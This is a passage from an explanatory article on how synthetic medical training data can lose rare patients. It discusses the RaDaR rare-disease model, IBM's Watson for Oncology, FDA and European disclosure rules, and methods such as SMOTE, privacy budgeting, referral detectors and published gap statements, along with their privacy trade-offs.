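Nearly 2,000 rare diseases still have no cases in RaDaR's training data, because the database doesn't list their symptoms and the team could not write synthetic cases without them. The model improved somewhat on diseases without synthetic cases, but its accuracy on them was lower.

Synthetic data can also leave out unusual patients whose disease is in the database. Nearly every synthetic patient has at least one of the common symptoms, because the second step adds them. A real patient with none of these symptoms would have few or no counterparts in the synthetic data.

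The third step can also lose links between symptoms because it draws each symptom separately. If two symptoms each occur in half of all patients and always occur together, separate draws would give both symptoms to only 25% of synthetic patients, and one without the other to 50%. The language model might correct some of these errors in the last step, but only if it can detect them.

To use this method, the hospitals in the emergency-department example would need published facts about torn aortas in pregnancy. Doctors could specify that a fifth of the patients have no chest pain, as Alter and colleagues found for torn aortas in general. But four real cases are too few to show whether that figure is right for pregnant patients.

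The tests also included only patients with a rare disease, so they don't measure how often RaDaR would suggest one for somebody with an ordinary illness. That rate matters because the synthetic data make very rare diseases far more common in training than in life.

#### Doctors using the model

The team also ran a randomised trial in which 76 doctors diagnosed past cases of rare disease. Doctors who used RaDaR and the internet were right 49% of the time, compared with 28% for doctors who used the internet without any language model. The trial shows the model can help doctors, but not how much of the improvement came from the synthetic data.

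The doctors who used RaDaR were also more confident when they were wrong. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the other group. A doctor who trusts the model this much may stop looking for a disease the model left off its list.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, is an older and much less successful example of training on invented patients. It had assisted in the care of more than 84,000 patients, according to Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018). In 2018, the medical news site STAT described internal IBM presentations from 2017 that severely criticised the product. The AI Incident Database reproduces the full article as *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

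Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, had devised the training cases with IBM engineers. One or two doctors per type of cancer taught the program which treatments to recommend. By July 2017, it had learned from 635 cases of lung cancer but only 106 of ovarian cancer. According to the presentations, nobody had consulted a statistician about these numbers.

The presentations mention "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, the program recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warns against giving it to such patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a system test and that no real patient had received the recommendation.

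#### IBM's reply

IBM said it had improved Watson continuously, with 11 software releases in a year. According to *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018), the company said STAT's account was neither accurate nor timely.

An IBM spokesman defended training Watson on invented cases in *IBM's Watson gave unsafe recommendations for treating cancer* (2018), saying the team had started with real patients but found it hard to update the program whenever treatment guidelines changed. He added that invented cases can include conditions that matter for treatment but may be missing from a random sample of patients.

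The second argument is a good one. If the 106 ovarian cases had been a random sample of real patients, a type of patient who makes up 1% of all patients would have had a 34% chance of being absent. Doctors who choose the cases can make sure to include her, but only if they think of her, and they also have to get her treatment right.

#### How similar are invented cases to statistical synthetic data?

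Watson's training cases, like Synthea's simulated patients, could contain only what their authors thought to include. They did not come from a generator fitted to patient records, so they couldn't lose rare patients in the ways such a generator does.

STAT's sources blamed the reported faults on the small number of cases and the reliance on a few doctors' preferences, which sometimes departed from national guidelines. These faults mostly differ from the loss of rare cases, because a program trained this way can learn a questionable treatment even for a common type of patient. The article doesn't say whether any training case involved severe bleeding, so the bevacizumab recommendation is not clear evidence that a rare case was missing.

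Watson does share one important fault with statistical synthetic data. The tests of both were poorly designed to expose errors. IBM had published studies that compared the program's recommendations with those of cancer doctors, but one of the internal presentations said the studies' design made negative findings unlikely.

RaDaR's developers also used invented cases, but they drew on a reference database covering thousands of diseases and tested the model on real patients from four hospitals. The comparison is imperfect because recommending a treatment differs from naming a disease, but it suggests that inventing cases is less of a problem than failing to check them against real patients.

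### What developers have to disclose

Doctors who used Watson for Oncology could easily have misunderstood how IBM had trained it. Product information from February 2017 described the program as comparing patients with thousands of historical cases. In 2018, an IBM executive said the program had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's historical patient data.

#### United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. In the draft, the agency asks companies that use synthetic data to support an application to explain how they generated the data and why the data are suitable for the purpose.

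The draft recommends giving users a label that describes the sources of the training data, the number of patients and their demographic mix. This list doesn't mention synthetic data, so a hospital could read a label that follows the list closely and still not learn that the device was trained partly on synthetic images.

The draft does discuss rare cases, using the example of a training dataset with only a few patients who have a rare presentation of a disease. Users may benefit from knowing about this limitation when the model suggests that presentation as a diagnosis. But failing to suggest it is the more dangerous error, and a warning that appears only alongside the suggestion would not help then.

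The draft also recommends two practices that could reveal more. Results should be reported by subgroup, including disease severity, with confidence intervals, and test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. A test on real patients from another hospital could expose a gap in the synthetic data if the test included enough of the missing cases.

The draft isn't binding. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its lower-priority list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027. MedTech Dive quotes Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, as saying that developers already have to train AI on data that reflect the patients it is meant for. This is hard to check in a synthetic dataset, because the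 overall mix of ages and sexes can be right while a rare kind of patient is missing.

#### Britain and Europe

Regulators are also working on rules for *generative* devices, which produce new text or images. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August and asked for comments on how to assess and monitor them. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that the British regulator, the MHRA, is developing its own approach. But these rules might not cover an ordinary scan classifier trained on generated images, because the classifier doesn't generate anything itself.

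*Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (Yalic, September 2025), a white paper from a working group of the European data association BDVA, lists uncertainty about legal governance and benchmarking standards among the remaining gaps. It favours wider use of synthetic health data but calls for clearer rules.

#### Proposals from researchers

Folguera-Profitós and colleagues want developers to disclose any use of synthetic images in building, training or testing a model. *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025) proposes similar rules for tables of patient records. Developers would have to publish the generation method, its settings and the source code, and tell users about synthetic training data when a model goes into use.

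Koul and colleagues are concerned about *synthetic trust*, their term for unwarranted confidence in models trained on synthetic data. They give the example of 1,000 synthetic records generated from ten Native American patients. If three of the ten have diabetes, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 65%. Someone who treats the records as 1,000 real people would calculate an interval of 27% to 33%, although the data still come from the same ten.

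They also suggest numerical limits, including a drop in sensitivity (recall) of no more than 5% for under-represented groups. This limit is useful for groups with hundreds of real test cases. But if the test set has only four pregnant patients with torn aortas, missing one more lowers recall by 25 percentage points, so the hospitals could not tell whether a model met the limit.

### Can anyone trace harm to a missing case?

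None of this evidence shows that a patient was harmed because synthetic training data lacked a rare case. The internal Watson documents don't mention any harmed patients. Morris writes that no patients were harmed, but the lack of any mention in the documents doesn't prove that. The imaging review covers test results, and the RaDaR trial had doctors work on past cases, so neither could have revealed an injury.

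This is only weak evidence that no harm has occurred, because such harm would be very hard to trace and the mistake behind it might never be noticed. The Berlin autopsy study suggests that many torn aortas already go undetected. If a model and a doctor both miss one, the hospital may record the death as a heart attack.

Anyone who notices a missed case still has to work out why the model failed. Models trained on real data miss rare cases too, so one missed case doesn't show that the synthetic data caused it. Suppose a model trained on the hospitals' real records would detect half of all pregnant patients with torn aortas, and the model trained on the synthetic file detects none. The hospitals would have to see five such patients, all missed, before bad luck became an unlikely explanation, since a model that detects half would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). In the example,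 seeing five such patients takes about 125,000 visits. If the model trained on real records would detect only a fifth, the hospitals would need 14 missed cases, or about 350,000 visits.

The product may change many times while those cases accumulate, as Watson for Oncology did with its 11 releases in a year. Investigators would need the version used for each patient and its training data. They would also need the source data, to check whether the generator lost the case or the source data never included it. The hospital, the developer and the supplier of the synthetic data may each hold only part of this.

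It is also hard to separate the model's part in an error from the doctor's. Memorial Sloan Kettering stressed that treatment decisions require the treating doctor's judgement, as they do with most diagnostic software. A missed diagnosis will therefore usually be recorded as the doctor's mistake, even if the doctor would have ordered a scan without the model's reassuring result.

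## Ways to keep rare cases, and what they cost

Harm from a missing case is very hard to trace afterwards, so it makes sense to prevent the loss or at least limit the damage. Data holders and developers can do this at several stages, from the source data to the finished model. Each method addresses only some of the causes of the loss, and some methods put the rare patients in the source data at risk.

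### Blending rare cases with SMOTE

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, introduced the best-known repair. The name stands for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. It enlarges a rare class in four steps:

1. Pick a real case from the rare class.
2. Find its nearest neighbours in the same class, usually five.
3. Choose one of these neighbours at random.
4. Create a new case at a random point on the straight line between the two.

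If x is the real case, y is the neighbour and u is a random number between 0 and 1, then

new case = x + u × (y − x)

For example, if a patient is 30 with a blood pressure of 180 and a neighbour is 38 with a blood pressure of 140, then u = 0.25 gives a new patient aged 32 with a blood pressure of 170.

Copying the rare cases works less well than blending them. A decision tree trained on copies draws tight boundaries around the few real cases, so it recognises only patients who closely resemble them. Blended cases, such as those SMOTE creates, widen those boundaries. On mammography data with 260 abnormal examples and 10,923 normal ones, Chawla and colleagues found that heavy copying produced larger trees than SMOTE did, and that those trees were worse at recognising abnormal examples.

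SMOTE creates new examples by blending pairs of real ones, which can help when a model ignores a class because it has so few examples. It can't bring back a missing case, because it needs at least two real examples to blend, and each value in the blend falls within the range set by those two.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.81 to 0.88. But in the paper's own tests of stronger models, which combine many trees, SMOTE made no consistent difference to AUC. Choosing a better threshold for raising an alarm balanced the detection rates of the rare and common classes better than SMOTE did, without creating any data.

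*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested SMOTE on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. SMOTE lowered the AUC by about 0.01. SMOTE and two simpler ways of balancing the classes also made the predicted risks less accurate. The rarest outcome in these tests made up 1.85% of its dataset, 37 times the share of torn aortas in the emergency department example.

Balancing can greatly distort risk estimates for rarer conditions. If the hospitals balance a dataset of 50 torn aortas and 99,950 other visits, the model's odds become 1,999 times too high, and a patient with a real risk of 0.1% gets an estimate of 67%. Dividing the odds by 1,999 should correct this, but Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration didn't always work.

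#### How the blended cases expose real people

SMOTE also has a serious privacy problem. *SMOTE and Mirrors* (Ganev, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks that need only the published data and the knowledge that SMOTE produced it.

If the file contains both real and blended records, the attacker looks for three records on a straight line. The middle one must be synthetic. Removing all these middle records leaves the real patients' records.

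If the file contains only blended records, an attacker can find the lines that run through at least three of those records and calculate where the lines cross. A point where three or more lines meet represents a real patient. On eight standard datasets, every record this attack rebuilt was real. It recovered 85% of the real rare cases on average, and all of them in datasets with at least 20 common cases for each rare one.

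Suppose the hospitals apply SMOTE to the four pregnant patients with torn aortas. Each patient has only three possible neighbours, so every blended record lies on one of the six lines joining pairs of patients, and three of these lines meet at each patient. If the hospitals publish 60 blended records, there is about a 99% chance that every line has at least three records on it. The attacker can then find where the lines meet and work out all four patients' exact measurements, even though the file contains none of their original records.

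The attacks depend on the file having precise numerical columns and on no three real patients lying on one line. Versions of SMOTE that place new records near the line between two real ones, instead of on it, would probably stop these attacks, but Ganev and colleagues expect others to work. They also note that a common privacy check, which measures the distance between synthetic and real records, failed to detect the leak.

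In *Balancing your dataset*, Ganev still considers SMOTE useful for internal experiments where privacy isn't a concern. But releasing a model trained on the blended records is a privacy risk, even if the hospitals keep the records themselves secret. When Ganev and colleagues attacked models trained with SMOTE to find out whose records were in the training data, the attack's average AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for models trained without it.

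The outside team could instead apply SMOTE to a synthetic file that already satisfies differential privacy. This wouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but SMOTE could only blend cases the generator had kept.

### Generating chosen cases on request

Some generators accept a description, such as "pregnant, torn aorta", and produce only records that match it. The hospitals could request 50 such records instead of relying on chance. Andrey and colleagues call this trivial for generators that explicitly model the group as a column.

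This solves the problem of too few draws, and the team can correct the inflated frequency afterwards. But the 50 patients would still have symptoms learned from only four people, or taken from patients who weren't pregnant. RaDaR, the rare-disease model, avoided this by using symptom frequencies from a medical database.

Asking a generator for a rare group can also produce records that closely resemble real people. *SNPgen* (2026) describes a generator of artificial genetic data for people with a chosen disease. By one measure, 40.0% of the synthetic people with type 2 diabetes were unusually close to a real person, compared with 4.7% in the whole dataset. However, attacks designed to identify whose data the generator had learned from did no better than chance. Closeness to a real record is also a poor measure of privacy, so the 40.0% figure justifies further tests but doesn't prove a leak.

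The main limitation is that somebody has to think of the case. A table with 20 yes-or-no columns has 1,140 sets of three columns, each with eight possible combinations of answers. That makes 9,120 combinations of just three values, far more than doctors could go through one by one.

### Spending more of the privacy budget on small groups

When privacy noise causes the loss, the data holder can add less noise where it does the most damage. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) lists a larger ε for minority groups as a possible strategy. A data holder can also keep ε the same for everyone but divide it differently.

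In the earlier example, the hospitals had a total budget of 1 for 100 tables, which meant noise with an average size of 100 in every count. If they instead use half the budget on one table that counts torn aortas in pregnant and other patients, the average size of the noise falls to 2 in that table and rises to 198 in the other 99. Noise of 198 changes a common count, such as 20,000 patients with chest pain, by only about 1%.

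The hospitals now have a usable count of torn aortas, but a downstream model also needs the patients' symptoms. If the hospitals use the same half of the budget to count five symptoms, each count gets noise with an average size of 10. Among all 50 patients with torn aortas, a symptom that 40 of them share might be counted as 30 or 50, so it still looks common. Among the four pregnant patients, every true count is between 0 and 4, so the noise hides it.

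Reducing the noise in those five counts to an average of 1 would take an ε of 5 for the pregnant patients. An attacker who was 50% sure that a particular woman was among them could then become up to 99.3% sure.

A larger privacy budget also does little for a small group if the generator doesn't use it for that group. In the American Community Survey test by Andrey and colleagues, raising ε from 1 to 10 reduced AIM's average error for Black men only from 8.6% to 8.2% when everyone shared one generator. When each group had its own generator, the error fell from 8.1% to 4.4%. Each separate generator can use the full budget because each person's record goes into only one of them. But ε = 10 is a weak privacy guarantee, and these groups had thousands of members.

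Some developers give up the formal guarantee and test privacy by experiment. *PSyGenTAB* (2026) does this and reports that its synthetic data preserved useful signals for prediabetes, which affected 4,631 people, or 1.8% of one dataset. The result doesn't show that the method would work for a condition that affected only four people.

### Protecting outliers more strongly

Other researchers want to give unusual people more protection, because differential privacy leaves them more exposed in practice. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) found that the noise added for differential privacy removed more of the measured leakage from random records than from high-risk ones. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that the smallest groups were the most exposed to attacks that reveal who was in the training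 data. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes setting different limits for different groups on how much each record can affect training, so that the risks become more equal.

Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, go further and reduce the influence of each unusual record. Their method works as follows:

1. Spend a tenth of the privacy budget on noisy counts of how common each value is in each column.
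2. Score every record by adding up the rarity of its values: score = −Σ log(share of records with that value).
3. Give the 90% of records with the lowest scores a weight of 1. Give the others a weight of e^(−γ × (score − threshold)), where a larger γ reduces their influence more.
4. Multiply each record's contribution to the generator's statistics by its weight, add noise and generate the synthetic data.

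The score measures how unusual the values are in each column separately. It would flag the pregnant patients with torn aortas, since both pregnancy and a torn aorta are rare in the file, but it would miss a rare combination of common values.

A record's privacy loss in the last step is proportional to its weight w:

ε for one record ≤ ε for scoring + w × ε for generating

The weight also determines how much the generator learns from the record. The table shows both effects for the four pregnant patients, with a total ε of 4 and the same amount of noise in every row. A weight of 2 represents the opposite policy, giving the small group more influence, and isn't part of the method.

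| Weight | The four patients count as | Highest ε for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 patients | 7.6 |
| 1 | 4 patients | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 patients | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 patients | 1.1 |

At a fixed level of noise, every increase in what the generator learns from these patients weakens their protection by the same proportion, apart from a small fixed loss of protection from scoring.

The results so far are modest. Asiaee and colleagues planted 120 outliers in a simulated file of 6,000 records and measured the attacker's *advantage*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. At ε = 4, the advantage on the most unusual tenth of the records fell from 0.760 to 0.728, while the AUC of a classifier trained on the synthetic data fell from 0.734 to 0.720. An advantage of 0.728 still leaves these records badly exposed. It is also hard to interpret, because the same attack had an advantage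 of only about 0.01 across all records.

The method gave no consistent improvement on real census and credit data. On breast cancer data at ε = 1, it lowered the advantage only from 0.568 to 0.559, while the classifier's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.821.

Asiaee and colleagues report the classifier's overall accuracy, so the results don't show how much accuracy fell for the outliers. They acknowledge that the method may represent minorities less accurately and advise data holders to report utility for each subgroup.

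### Setting real cases aside

The hospitals could also keep a protected set of real rare cases and let approved developers use it in a secure computing environment. Or the hospitals could run the tests themselves, much as the Census Bureau does in its validation service. Real cases can't have the faults a generator introduces. Adding them to training also helps. In the four-generation medical experiment, a mixture that favoured unusual real records preserved more variety than one that didn't.

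The same case can't be used for both training and testing. If the hospitals reserve 25 of the 50 torn aortas for testing and the model detects all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11%. The generator would also have only half as many cases to learn from. When there are very few cases, testing is probably the better use, because developers can create some training data from medical knowledge but need real patients to check whether the model works.

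Developers have to set the test cases aside before anyone oversamples the data or trains a generator. Otherwise, synthetic records based partly on test patients end up in the training data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE contain this error. They also cite an investigation of more than 20 studies on predicting preterm birth. The studies had reported nearly perfect scores, which fell sharply when the investigators separated the test data first.

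Controlled access costs money and slows developers down. It also doesn't remove the privacy risk, since a trained model can reveal information about the patients in its training data, and repeated tests can reveal information about those in the test set.

### Referring patients to a doctor

A downstream model can abstain and refer a patient to a doctor when the patient is too different from the synthetic records the model was trained on. A simple detector measures the distance from each patient to the nearest synthetic record and refers everyone beyond a threshold. This limits the harm from cases missing from the synthetic data without using any more information about the patients in the source data.

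The detector works only if the missing patients look unfamiliar, and they often don't. In the emergency department example, 100 pregnant patients have chest or back pain, and four of them have a torn aorta. If the generator loses those four, the synthetic file will still contain many pregnant patients with the same pain and a harmless diagnosis. A new patient with a torn aorta will resemble them, so the detector won't refer her.

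Suppose the team sets the threshold so that the detector refers 1% of ordinary visits, or about 1,000 in every 100,000. If pregnant patients with torn aortas look ordinary, the detector will refer only about one in 100 of them. A rule that refers every pregnant patient with chest or back pain would send just 100 patients to a doctor, including all four with torn aortas. But the team would write that rule only if it knew the file was unreliable for this group.

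Privacy noise can make the detector worse. If setting negative counts to zero has filled the file with invented patients, the detector may fail to flag an unusual new patient who resembles them.

The model's own uncertainty isn't a reliable warning, since the model may estimate a risk close to zero for a kind of patient missing from its training data. Tests on synthetic visits can show how often a detector would interrupt doctors, but measuring how many dangerous conditions it catches requires real cases.

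### Documenting the gaps

The cheapest repair is a statement of which groups the data holder suppressed, merged or couldn't check. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) points out that protecting confidentiality always reduces data quality, and that the extent depends on the producer's choices. The hospitals know what choices they made, so they could publish something like this with their file:

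| Group | Statement to users |
|---|---|
| All patients with torn aortas | We compared their number and main symptoms with the real records and tested a model on 25 real cases. |
| Pregnant patients with torn aortas | We had fewer than 10 cases, possibly none. We merged them with other patients and did not test a model on them. Do not use the file to rule out this condition. |
| Rare conditions not on this list | We did not check them. |

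The words "possibly none" help protect patients, because the statement doesn't confirm that any such patient exists. The outside team still learns enough to write the referral rule for pregnant patients.

Documentation helps only if people write it and read it, and it doesn't restore data. According to Intharah and colleagues, developers of clinical prediction models who follow the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI should explain why and how they corrected for rare outcomes, and report any recalibration. Yet in 23 of the 110 applications of SMOTE that Intharah and colleagues examined in full, the developers didn't state whether they had oversampled before or after setting the test data aside.

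### The patient in the file and the next patient

If the hospitals reveal less about the four pregnant patients, those patients are safer from exposure, but a model may be worse at recognising the next such patient, putting her in more danger.

The first argument for privacy is that the four patients came to the hospital for treatment, not to provide training data. If the synthetic file exposes them, the hospitals can't undo it. Patients who hear about such a leak may refuse to share their records, which would make rare cases even scarcer in the data. A model can also learn very little from four cases, because any pattern among them may be due to chance.

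Those who put safety first can reply that a torn aorta can kill within hours, whereas exposure requires an attacker who knows something about the patient and chooses to look. The file will always contain only four of these patients, but the model will encounter more of them the more it is used, about 400 in 10 million visits. And if privacy protection makes the model fail on people with rare conditions, the group it was meant to protect gets worse care.

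For a public file with only four such patients, the argument for privacy seems stronger, because the patients would be easy to identify and the model would gain little from their data. The hospitals can still help the next such patient by testing the model internally on the four, warning users about the gap and referring similar patients to a doctor. If they skip these steps, any harm from protecting the four patients' privacy falls entirely on the next one.

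The case for including the group gets stronger as the number of patients grows, because a generator can use a much smaller ε and still preserve a pattern that many patients share. For a condition this rare, finding enough patients would require pooling records with many more hospitals.
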